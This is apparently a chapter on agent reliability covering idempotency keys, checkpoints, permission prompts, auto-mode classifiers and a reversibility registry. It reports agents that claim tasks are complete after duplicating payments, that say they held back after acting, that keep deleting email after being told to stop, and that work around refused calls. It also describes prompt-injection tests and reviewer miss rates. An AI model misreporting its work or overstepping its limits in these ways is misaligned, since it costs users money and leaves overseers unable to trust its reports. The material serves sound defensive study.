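| Stop | $0 | $500 | $500 |
| Pay again as a new request | $500 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Check the bank's records, and pay again if they show no payment | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| Resend the first request in a form the bank recognises as a repeat | $500 | $500 | $500 |

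Good models, like careful people, check whether an action went through before trying it again. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, ran nine models on simulated services such as billing, email and software deployment. When the action had gone through and only the reply was missing, the six strongest models duplicated it in 0.5 percent of runs. When the request was still on its way, they duplicated it in 56 percent, because the check found no sign of the action and they sent the request again.

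Li also proves that checking alone can't solve the problem. Suppose an agent always gets Bob paid within *T* minutes if the first request failed. It must then send a second request within that time. But the first request may only be slow, and the bank may carry it out after more than *T* + λ minutes, where λ is how long the bank's records take to show a new payment. In that case, until the agent pays again, everything it can read is the same as if the request had failed. It therefore sends the second request, and Bob receives $1,000.

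An agent can avoid this by waiting, if there is a known limit on how long a request can stay in the queue. When every delayed request in Li's tests took 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking got 99 percent of runs right. But when the delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour got only 84 percent right, and the average run took 50 minutes.

Being able to check whether an action had gone through sometimes led to more duplicates. The strongest models duplicated 28 to 31 percent of actions that they could look up afterwards but couldn't safely repeat, compared with only 13 percent where the service offered no lookup. Without a lookup, they usually asked a human operator.

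### Resending the stored request

Lost replies were a problem long before agents existed, and programmers usually handle them with an idempotency key. An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a thermostat to 20 degrees is idempotent. A payment isn't, but a key can make it so. Before the first attempt, the program generates a random label (the key), stores it with the request and sends both. After a timeout, it resends the stored request unchanged, with the same label.

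The protection also depends on how the receiver handles the key. According to Stripe's *Idempotent requests*, the payment company saves its response to the first request made with each key and returns that response to any repeat. If a later request uses the same key with different details, Stripe returns an error. Adyen, another payment company, likewise tells customers in *API idempotency* that they can safely retry with the same key after a timeout.

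The first attempt needs the key too, because a network can deliver a single request twice. The agent then receives an ordinary confirmation, so even a better model can't notice the error and correct it. In Li's tests, double delivery duplicated the action in 74 percent of runs for GPT-6 Astra and 75 percent for the much weaker GPT-5.4 mini.

An ordinary program retries a payment by resending the stored request exactly, but an agent writes a new tool call. It may copy the old call exactly from its context, or it may reword the memo, change the amount or make up a new key. In Yagubyan's experiments, agents varied their arguments more than their choice of tools, and a bank can't tell that two differently worded requests are meant to make the same payment. Programmers normally give each new request its own key, so a model that has learned this habit may consistently defeat the protection by giving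 each retry a new key.

### Who makes the key?

If the payment tool has a field for an idempotency key, the model can fill it in. When Li added such a field to every action that wasn't already safe to repeat, four models attached keys in 98 percent of runs, and duplicates fell from 28 to 4 percent. Agents sent 432 repeats with the original key while a first request was still on its way, and none caused a duplicate. In two cases an agent changed the key, for example by adding "-retry1" to it, and both times the action happened twice.

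The model also has to pick the right key from those in its context. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave models a timed-out request, the valid key and the rules for using it, plus a second, useless key. When the prompt called the useless one a "Candidate recovery key", GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in only 10 of 40 decisions. It retried with the useless key in 11, risking a duplicate payment, and left 19 unresolved. When the label was "Alternative key string", it reused the valid key 39 times. The first label does sound like advice, and the models ran with their reasoning turned off. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra made no mistakes under either label.

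The harness can compute the key from the request. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* recommends hashing the workflow's identifier, the task type and the request body together. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and the same text always gives the same code. If the agent writes the same payment again, the harness computes the same key and the bank recognises the repeat.

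This works only if the text is the same. If the first memo was "Invoice 118" and the second is "Payment for invoice 118", the codes differ and Bob is paid twice. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a variant that computes the key from selected fields only. If those fields are the payee and the amount, the memo no longer matters. But if the company owes Bob for two $500 invoices on the same day, the second payment looks like a repeat, and Bob never gets it. An Amazon article excerpted on Hypothesis, a site for annotating web pages, describes the same problem with virtual servers, where a customer who sends two identical requests may want two servers. The article recommends a key that the caller supplies, because only the caller knows what it intended.

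*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) adds the time, rounded to an interval, to the formula for the key, so that a company can deliberately repeat a payment later. With ten-minute intervals, however, a request sent at 11:59 and its retry at 12:01 get different keys. The paper's harness also checks whether the action has already happened before it retries. At the highest rate of faults, it cut the share of runs with duplicates from 72 to 20 percent on one task. The comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the unprotected agent was told to retry without checking and to leave out keys. In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did at least as well as the full design, so the gain is little evidence that the computed keys help.

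In the third design, the harness generates a single key as soon as it has authorised the payment, and stores it with the complete request before contacting the bank. After a timeout, it resends the stored request and key without calling the model, so the wording stays the same.

The next table compares the designs when the first payment went through. Bob should end up with $500 in the first two rows and $1,000 in the third.

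| What the agent asks for next | Model chooses the key | Key computed from payee, amount and memo | Harness fixes the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same payment, worded identically | $500 if the model copies the key, otherwise $1,000 | $500 | $500 |
| The same payment with a new memo | $500 and an error message if the model copies the key, otherwise $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| A second payment that Bob is owed, worded identically | $1,000 if the model writes a new key | $500 | $1,000 |

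The last column is correct only if the harness can distinguish a retry from a new payment. This is easy when the harness retries the call itself, but hard when it reports the timeout to the model and the model responds with another payment call. Li suggests fixing one key per intention and overwriting any key the model supplies on a retry, but this still requires a way to establish that the intention is the same. As a precaution, the harness could refuse further payments to Bob until the outcome of the first is confirmed.

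The harness's messages to the model also matter. One version of the harness in Li's tests included a notice that it would check before any repeat. With this notice, GPT-6 Sol asked the human operator less often and retried more, and its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 percent when requests were still on their way. Automatic retries without keys were worse still, lowering the share of runs in which everything happened exactly once from 72 to 50 percent, because the harness had repeated the action before the model saw any error.

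None of these designs checks whether $500 was the right amount. If the model misread the invoice, the bank will still make the wrong payment, even if the key works perfectly and prevents a duplicate.

### Restoring the agent but not the bank

So far the agent has remembered its first attempt, but after a crash it may not. Many harnesses save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's context and other working data, and return to the latest one when something fails. If that checkpoint was saved before the payment, the restored agent has no record of paying Bob, even though the bank has already sent the money, so it pays him again.

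In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank that rejected repeated reference numbers. The agent ran in Claude Code with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B as its model. In all ten trials where the agent was restored to a checkpoint, it made the transfer again with a new reference number, and the bank accepted it. Ten trials without a restoration produced no duplicates. The researchers placed the checkpoint just before the transfer, so the experiment demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how often it occurs in practice.

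Zheng and colleagues attribute the new reference numbers to variation in a model's output even at temperature zero. A deterministic server would help only if the restored context matched the original exactly, but storing the original number works regardless of what the model generates.

A restored agent can also lose its record of having used an approval. In two trials, the restored agent still had a single-use approval that it had already used. A service that checked only whether the approval was genuine accepted it again both times, while a service that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

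Zheng and colleagues found reports of repeated or leftover tool effects in all 12 of the agent frameworks they surveyed, including repeated charges in one and re-sent emails in another. No framework guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. They propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the checkpoint. After the agent is restored from a checkpoint, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the call matched an old one in substance, the agent would get the old result. If it differed, say in the recipient, the harness would block it until someone explicitly started a new branch of work.

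They have not built this system, and the second model would face the two-invoices problem again, because another $500 payment to Bob may repeat the first or settle a new debt. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) describes REMIT, a later system that uses a similar remedy.

### Replaying the record

A durable execution system goes further and records every step, so that a crash never sends the agent back to an earlier decision. Temporal (2025) explains how its system, which OpenAI uses to run the web version of Codex, does this for agents. The developer writes the loop itself as a workflow, which must be deterministic, and puts everything unpredictable, including each model call and tool call, into separate units called activities. When an activity finishes, the system writes its result to an event history.

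Suppose the agent pays Bob, then asks his company for a receipt, and the machine crashes before the receipt arrives. The history contains three finished activities:

1. The model's output: pay Bob $500, memo "Invoice 118"
2. The payment tool's result: confirmed
3. The model's output: ask Bob's company for a receipt

Another machine now runs the workflow from the beginning. As in the replays that test a harness, the system supplies the three stored results instead of making live calls, so the model makes neither decision again and the bank receives no second request. When the workflow reaches the unfinished receipt request, it resumes making live calls.

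Replay reuses the model's recorded outputs instead of calling it again for the same step, so it doesn't need the seeds or batch-invariant kernels that make a model's output repeatable. In Temporal's example, a travel-booking agent books flights to Whistler and crashes before finding a hotel. If it restarts with its history, it looks for a hotel in Whistler, whereas without that history it might book flights to Japan as well. Replay also preserves bad decisions, so if the agent had chosen Whistler because it misunderstood the request, it would still look for a hotel there.

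### After the payment, before the record

A gap remains because an activity enters the history as complete only once it has reported back, as Temporal's *Activity Definition* warns. If the bank pays Bob and the machine crashes before reporting the payment, the history contains the decision to pay but no result. Temporal's *Activity Execution* adds that the system can't detect this loss directly, so it waits for a timeout and then runs the activity again. The timeout is now between the machine and its own records, but those records still don't show whether Bob has been paid.

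A crash slightly earlier does no harm. If the machine fails after the model has written the payment call but before the system has stored it, no money has moved. The model only has to write the call again, perhaps with a different memo.

Changing the order of the steps doesn't solve the problem. If the system writes "paid" before contacting the bank and crashes in between, Bob gets nothing but is recorded as paid. Amazon's durable execution software lets developers choose either approach, according to AWS's *Idempotency and retries*. By default, the software reruns an interrupted step, so the action may happen twice. Alternatively, it can record that a step has started before running it, then report an error after an interruption instead of repeating the step.

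AWS recommends the second option, with retries turned off, for charging a card through a service that can't recognise repeated requests. The step then runs "at most once", which is AWS's own name for the setting. AWS also states that the step is guaranteed to run exactly once, but if the machine crashes after recording the start and before contacting the bank, the payment never happens.

The bank's ledger and the agent's history are on different computers, and a crash can always fall between a change to one and a change to the other. The agent's side therefore can't close the gap alone. The bank has to recognise the repeated request, or at least be able to confirm that the first one failed and can no longer go through. Liu and colleagues use essentially this rule to judge whether a retry is justified:

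A retry is safe if the receiver enforces the original key, or if the evidence proves that the first request has ended without effect.

If the bank accepts keys, the system stores the model's payment call with a key and sends both to the bank, which pays Bob and records the key. The machine then crashes before the system saves the result. When it restarts, the system finds a payment with no result and resends the stored request with the same key. The bank returns its original confirmation, so Bob is paid $500 only once and the history now contains the result.

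Developers can still break the protection against duplicates by generating the key in the wrong place. AWS warns that a key made outside a recorded step changes on replay, which turns the retry into a new payment. Temporal suggests combining the identifiers of the workflow run and the activity, which stay the same across retries. But the key changes if an employee restarts a stalled task as a new run. Under the older version of Stripe's API, Stripe may also delete a key once it is at least 24 hours old, and then treat the same request as new. An agent that crashed on Friday night and resumes on Monday should look for the payment before resending it.

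Many receivers don't accept keys, so the company has to choose between risking a duplicate and risking a missed action. A second reminder about a meeting is a small nuisance, so the harness can resend it. A second $500 payment is worse than a late one, so the harness should stop and let someone check with the bank. The agent may not alert that person to the problem. In 90 percent of the runs in which Li's agents had duplicated an action, they reported the task as completed. The harness can list the calls that timed out itself.

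## Asking before acting: permission prompts in Claude Code

An approval gate checks a tool call before the harness runs it, so it might catch a payment of the wrong amount, which an idempotency key can't. Claude Code long asked its users to approve nearly every command and file change. Anthropic has published figures on how users responded to those prompts, and has since handed most of the decisions to a second model.

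### Where the gate sits

In the notation for one round, the gate comes between the action and the observation:

Sᵣ → Yᵣ → Aᵣ → gate → Oᵣ → Sᵣ₊₁

At that point the model has written its call and the harness has parsed it, but nothing outside the harness has changed. If the gate approves the call, the harness runs it. Otherwise, the harness returns a refusal notice as the observation, and the loop continues. The model may then ask the user what to do, or it may try another way to reach the same goal, so the gate has to check the next attempt too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes such workarounds as normal agent behaviour.

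Permission prompts often give the user little information about the action they are approving. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, and a few only ask whether to allow "this action". A programmer can judge a command that deletes one named file, but `python3 setup.py` looks routine and doesn't show what the script will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative.

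A fixed rule or a second model can take the person's place. The table shows what each might do with a refund call.

| Who decides | What happens to the call | Same decision every time? | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person | Reads the order number and amount, then clicks | No | Approving without reading |
| A fixed rule | Allows refunds up to the price of a returned item | Yes, if the data are the same | Missing a case its writer didn't foresee |
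| A second model | Compares the call with the customer's message and the shop's policy | Not necessarily | Misjudging what the user authorised |

Fixed rules can also be far too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that let shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent had allowed every command, and another 43 percent had rules that Anthropic considers practically equivalent. A rule allowing any Python program, for example, lets the agent write and run code that can do almost anything the user can.

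### From approving to watching

Anthropic's figures from February 2026 show how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Interruptions rose too, from 5 percent of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9 percent among experienced users. (A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.)

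Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each action and watch the agent instead, stepping in when something goes wrong. It concludes that a legal requirement to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

Practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* gave a less flattering explanation for repeated approval, saying that they clicked through familiar prompts and skipped review under time pressure, out of habit or fatigue. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more permissive to begin with. The extra interruptions favour Anthropic's reading, since someone who had stopped paying attention would be unlikely to interrupt more often. But most interruptions had little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 percent), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17 percent).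 Stopping a dangerous action wasn't among the five reasons Anthropic lists.

Watching also works only if there is time to step in. A programmer who notices a bad edit a minute later can usually restore the file. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, and Summer Yue's agent kept clearing her email after she had told it to stop. Someone who is only watching will usually learn of a mistaken payment, or a deletion without a backup, after it has happened.

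Claude Code also pauses on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. In about a third of its pauses, it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 11 percent it asked for approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not pause at the right moments.

### How much a reviewer catches

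In Anthropic's August figures, users approved 97 percent of permission prompts. This rate is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one call in a thousand is wrong, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of them. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude proposed, though people can reject a plan just because they prefer another approach.

A better test is to plant a command that a reviewer should reject. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew only that they were in a coding study, and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 143 times, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session to about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

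Auto mode had allowed only six of the commands that a person rejected. If these testers had reviewed every command that auto mode allowed, the total would have risen from 937 to 943.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so a company's engineers might be more careful with their own database. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Still, manual review would have to improve a lot from a catch rate of 13.6 percent to match 89 percent.

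In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) got much better results from people with no software background. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unrequested ones. They read plain descriptions, such as "permanently delete an old work timesheet", and took a couple of minutes to get through the whole simulated day. Not all the unrequested actions were harmful. Most people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad it did.

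A second group in Yan's study had a model that let eight harmless actions through and referred the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. This group blocked 53.9 percent of the unrequested actions. A third group wrote its own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, which slightly weakens the comparison.

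### A second model at the gate

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how the automatic reviewer works. Fixed rules first allow read-only tools and edits to files inside the project, which the user can review later through version control. Most other calls go to a classifier, a second model that decides whether to block them.

The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. Only the calls it flags go to the second stage, which reasons before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so a plausible justification can't sway the decision.

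Anthropic tested the system on three sets of actions. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Test set | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real calls from Anthropic employees' sessions | Wrongly blocked | 8.5 | 0.4 |
| 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | Wrongly allowed | 6.6 | 17 |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send private data out | Wrongly allowed | 1.8 | 5.7 |

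The second stage removes nearly all the unnecessary blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. The 17 percent figure is the most relevant to ordinary work but the least precise, because it represents only about nine of 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be between 9 and 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user's request as consent to it. For example, a request to "clean up" some work doesn't authorise overwriting its history.

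Blocking an action by mistake usually does little harm, because the agent receives the reason and tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code prompts the user.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. People may choose a mode based on the task, though, so the mode itself may not explain the difference. Since August 2026, auto mode has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. The company still recommends that people manually review high-stakes changes to production systems.

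Outside researchers found much higher error rates on harder tasks. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the automatic reviewers in Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on deliberately ambiguous tasks in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files it may delete. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the reviewer approves.

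In the original runs, the three reviewers approved 54 to 93 percent of the actions that went too far and blocked 10 to 37 percent of the permitted ones. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating which files, jobs or services the agent could touch, and resubmitted the same actions. The table shows the percentages for both versions.

| Reviewer | Wrongly allowed, original request | Wrongly allowed, limits stated | Wrongly blocked, original request | Wrongly blocked, limits stated |
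|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67 | 8 | 42 | 2 |
| Codex | 92 | 20–26 | 10 | 3 |
| Qwen Code | 80 | 20 | 29 | 2 |

Some of these errors came from chance. Claude Code's reviewer judged the same 24 excessive actions three times under the original requests and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them. But most of the errors came from missing information, which voting across repeated reviews cannot supply. For 132 of the 143 excessive actions across the three products, the rule that made the action excessive appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

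Stronger reviewer models didn't supply it either. With them, Codex and Qwen Code missed slightly more actions that should have been blocked. Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the stronger model returned no verdict at the second stage, and the harness blocks an action when there is no verdict. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked far more permitted actions.

When the agents repeated the complete tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no excessive actions in 384 runs. But the researchers had taken those limits from the answer key, and a user who writes them from memory may leave some out. For the refund agent, an instruction such as "refund only orders returned in the last 30 days, and never more than the customer paid" would help both the agent and its reviewer. The shop could enforce the limit on the amount with a fixed rule.

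### When a prompt is worth its cost

Asking is worthwhile when the loss it can be expected to prevent exceeds its cost:

*p* × *L* × *c* > *a*

Here *p* is the probability that the call is wrong, *L* is the loss if it goes ahead, *c* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error and *a* is the cost of asking. If a wrong call would lose $100,000, one call in 1,000 is wrong and the reviewer catches half of the errors, a prompt is worth

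0.001 × $100,000 × 0.5 = $50

The value falls in proportion to the reviewer's attention.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Value of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 50% | $50 |
| Anthropic's testers, early in a session | 17% | $17 |
| Anthropic's testers, after 50 or more prompts | 5% | $5 |
| Someone who approves everything | 0% | $0 |

In Yan's study, the people who approved every action spent 142 seconds on 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each. For someone paid $60 an hour, that is 13 cents. Even a tired reviewer is therefore worth asking about a $100,000 mistake. A prompt about a $10 mistake is worth half a cent with the careful reviewer, so the harness should skip it. (A fuller calculation would also count the attention lost to each interruption and the good calls that a reviewer wrongly rejects.)

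The formula treats prompts separately, but each one may make the reviewer less attentive to the next. Suppose an agent makes 100 calls in a day, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. An error could lose $10 on 98 of the calls and $100,000 on each of the other two, which come late in the day. If the harness asks about all 100, and the reviewer is catching 5 percent of errors when the two dangerous calls arrive, the prompts save about $10 on average and cost $13. If it asks only about those two, and the reviewer is as alert as Anthropic's testers were early on, the prompts save $34 on average and cost 26 cents.

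This depends on the harness flagging the dangerous calls, since nobody reviews the calls it lets through. With these catch rates, the selective harness gives more protection if it flags at least 30 percent of the dangerous calls.

The gain in attention is less certain. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers, hypothesizes that people review less closely as requests accumulate, and Anthropic's testers behaved that way. But Yan's participants did no better with ten prompts than with 18, though 18 may be too few to tire anyone. A company could also use the time it saves to make the remaining prompts more informative, for example by showing whether the action can be undone, which a later section covers.

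Some errors are also easier to catch than others. A reviewer may well notice a $40,000 refund for a $40 order but has no reason to question a $500 payment to Bob unless the prompt shows his invoice. The catch rate should be measured on mistakes the agent actually makes, since reviewers may do much better on obvious ones.

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, extend this kind of reasoning, which they trace to work by Eric Horvitz, to tasks with many steps. If step *k* succeeds with probability *pₖ*, the chance that the first error after a check at step *i* occurs at step *m* is

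*pᵢ₊₁* × … × *pₘ₋₁* × (1 − *pₘ*)

Their program uses this and the time needed to check, find and redo bad steps to calculate when to interrupt the user. Frequent checks waste time when the agent is reliable, while a single check at the end can mean redoing most of the task. In a test with 48 people, the calculated checks cut the average time by 13.5 percent compared with checking only at the end, and 81 percent preferred them. The method depends on the agent being able to redo a bad step. That works for editing a picture, but the user has to check a payment before the agent makes it, even if the timing is inconvenient.

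### Whether agents know when to ask

An agent could spare its user most prompts if it asked only when it needed to. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can do this in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, using 300 programming and database tasks. People planted three to five gaps in each task, such as a missing value or two contradictory requirements. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who answered only questions about the gaps. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved at least once in three attempts.

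| Model | Database, full information | Database, had to ask | Programming, full information | Programming, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |

Part of the drop comes from compounding, because the agent can't complete a task without every answer. Claude resolved 61 percent of the gaps in the database tasks. If it resolved each gap independently at that rate, it would resolve all four in a typical task 14 percent of the time.

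To penalise agents that ask about everything, Trinh and colleagues combine precision *P*, the share of questions that were relevant, with recall *R*, the share of gaps resolved:

Ask-F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

An agent scores 14.5 percent if it resolves 80 percent of the gaps but asks 50 questions to do so, only 8 percent of them relevant. Claude scored 57.5 percent on the database tasks, the best result in either field.

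Asking everything at the start doesn't solve the problem. When Claude could read the task but not explore the database, it resolved only 11 percent of the gaps, because most became apparent only during the work. Training helped more. After the researchers rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for relevant questions and penalised it for irrelevant or repeated ones, it asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on databases also helped with programming. The models in the table are several versions old, so current ones may do better.

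Sometimes the agent should not act. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 263 pairs of tasks. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, so that the agent should act in one and refuse or ask in the other. An agent gets credit only if it handles both correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent. On average, the models acted correctly in 81 percent of the cases that required action and held back in 59 percent of those that didn't.

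The models were no more cautious when a mistake would change something. They correctly held back in 58.5 percent of state-changing tasks and 61.8 percent of tasks that only required information. Each model ran each task once, so the results don't measure how much a single model varies between runs. But on 16 pairs, nearly every model acted correctly when it should have acted, and at most one held back when it should have. An error that so many models share is unlikely to be chance, and a second model checking actions before they run might well make it too.

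In 2.6 percent of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then told the user that it had held back. In other runs, it noticed the problem only after acting. Seven models cancelled a passenger's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A gate in the harness would have paused the cancellation whether or not the model had noticed the problem. But the passenger had asked for the cancellation, so a reviewer who saw only that call would probably have approved it. The reviewer would also have needed to see the rebooking instructions to catch the contradiction.

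## Undoing an agent's actions: the Reversibility Classes registry and related systems

A reviewer who knows that an action is easy to undo can approve it quickly and spend more time on actions that aren't. Waghmare and Sufi propose a standard way to supply this information. Their system, Reversibility Classes, gives each tool call one of five labels before the harness runs it.

### Five classes

| Class | What recovery requires | Example | Suggested policy |
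|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing | Looking up an order | Act |
| R1, restorable | Putting back the saved earlier state | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
| R2, compensable | A known further action at a limited cost | Creating a database table, which another command can remove | Ask, or stay within an approved budget |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Closing a browser tab that contains an unsaved draft | Ask every time |
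| R4, irreversible | No action would be enough | Sending customer records to an outsider | Never act without approval |

R1 requires the three conditions for exact restoration given at the start: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to write it back, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. For example, a payroll log may record an employee's old salary, but someone can't use it to exactly undo a change if they lack permission to edit salaries or if the bank has already paid the wrong amount.

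The class depends on the arguments as well as the tool. A file-editing tool changes nothing if the agent only asks for a preview. The browser tool `browser_find` sounds harmless but can save its results to a file. The classifier therefore starts from the class of the tool's broadest effect and lowers it only if the arguments match a specific form known to be safer. Looking for dangerous words instead would miss any that the rule's author hadn't thought of.

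The class also depends on where the agent runs. A company that copies every file before an edit can lower private edits to R1, but only if the harness confirms before each call that the copy exists. The class for closing a tab depends on the browser. When Waghmare and Sufi reopened closed tabs, Chromium and Firefox restored unsaved text in a plain text box, but Safari didn't. All three lost unsaved text in a rich text editor.

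Unknown tools get R4. If that is too strict, the user sees an unnecessary prompt, whereas a mistaken R0 could let the agent delete the only copy of a file. Many tools come with descriptions supplied through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Whoever wrote the tool also wrote its description, so the classifier uses the description only if the company trusts its source. These descriptions also can't indicate that a further action could compensate for a tool's effect.

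### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 MCP servers with the help of AI. They put 62.1 percent in R0, 21.5 percent in R4, and the remaining 16.4 percent in the three classes in between. The R4 share is far above the 0.8 percent of calls that Anthropic labelled irreversible, but it is a share of tools rather than calls, and an agent may read files a hundred times for each message it sends. The registry also classes each tool by its broadest effect.

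The labels are drafts, and the only review so far is weak evidence that they are right. Sufi reviewed 150 of them, mostly by approving batches of ratings that an AI had proposed. He left two unrated for lack of information. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six lower.

| Registry label | Tools rated | Ratings that matched |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
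| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

The two sets of ratings mostly agree on which tools are harmless and which are irreversible, but disagree on the tools in between. The sample included every R1 and R2 tool, so the overall match rate of 51 percent is lower than it would be in a random sample. Weighting each class by its share of the registry gives a match rate of about 74 percent.

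The R1 row is more worrying, because R1 is the only class in which the agent may change something without asking. Sufi rated 30 of the 31 tools in that row higher. Some of the disagreement came from different assumptions about who might see a change. If an agent moves a meeting and the calendar emails everyone invited, the registry's convention is to classify only the move, while a cautious reviewer also counts the emails.

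### Replaying 2,158 runs

Waghmare and Sufi tested the classes on recordings of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks, a later version of τ-bench and AgentDojo, which hides malicious instructions in the results of tool calls. The recordings included 1,209 ordinary runs and 949 with malicious instructions. The attack succeeded in 47 of the 949, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of those 47.

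| When the harness asks | Harmful actions covered, out of 29 | Prompts in ordinary runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before every state-changing action | 18 | 1,895 |
| According to the classes, with a session guard | 29 | 1,904 |

The session guard tracks whether the agent has read any data. Suppose an agent reads private messages and then opens a web address that contains text from them. Opening a page normally counts as reading, but here it also sends the text to the site's owner. So once the agent has read any data, the guard treats opening a page on any unapproved site as R4.

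All 11 additional actions depended on this rule: when the researchers treated opening web pages as ordinary reading, coverage fell back to 18. The 11 also came from a single part of AgentDojo, a simulated Slack workspace, so the perfect score shows that the guard closes one particular gap. It provides little evidence about other attacks or the registry's labels, because the benchmarks used different tools, which the researchers had to classify separately.

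The classes added only nine prompts over 1,209 runs, but the effect was larger for agents that use the web. In ordinary Slack runs, prompts rose from 34 to 47. The replay counts only the points where the harness would have shown a prompt, so it doesn't measure how many attacks a person reading those prompts would have stopped.

### When a colleague has edited the same file

Even a correct R1 label is useful only if the restoration works. Waghmare and Sufi tested three ways of removing an agent's edit from a file. The first restores the saved copy of the whole file. The second does so only if nobody has changed the file since the agent's edit. The third, a three-way merge, compares the versions of the file from before the edit, just after it and now.

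Suppose an agent changes a price from 40 to 400 dollars, and a colleague then corrects the delivery time in another paragraph from five days to three. Restoring the saved copy corrects the price but also brings back the wrong delivery time. A merge undoes only the agent's change, so the price returns to 40 dollars and the delivery time stays at three days. The table shows the results, which were the same for all four test files.

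| After the agent's edit | Put back the whole file | Put back only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Restores it | Restores it | Restores it |
| A colleague edits another paragraph | Erases her work | Changes nothing | Removes only the agent's edit |
| A colleague edits the same line | Erases her work | Changes nothing | Changes nothing |

When a method changes nothing, the agent's mistake stays in the file until a person corrects it. This is slower, but it avoids replacing one error with another.

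The registry's documented way to undo an agent's commit also failed in tests with git, which keeps a project's history as a series of saved versions called commits. The registry says to go back by one commit. If a colleague has made a commit in the meantime, this removes hers from the history and leaves the agent's in place. Her file was still on disk in the tests, so she could have recovered it. A simple check that the latest commit was still the agent's prevented the problem.

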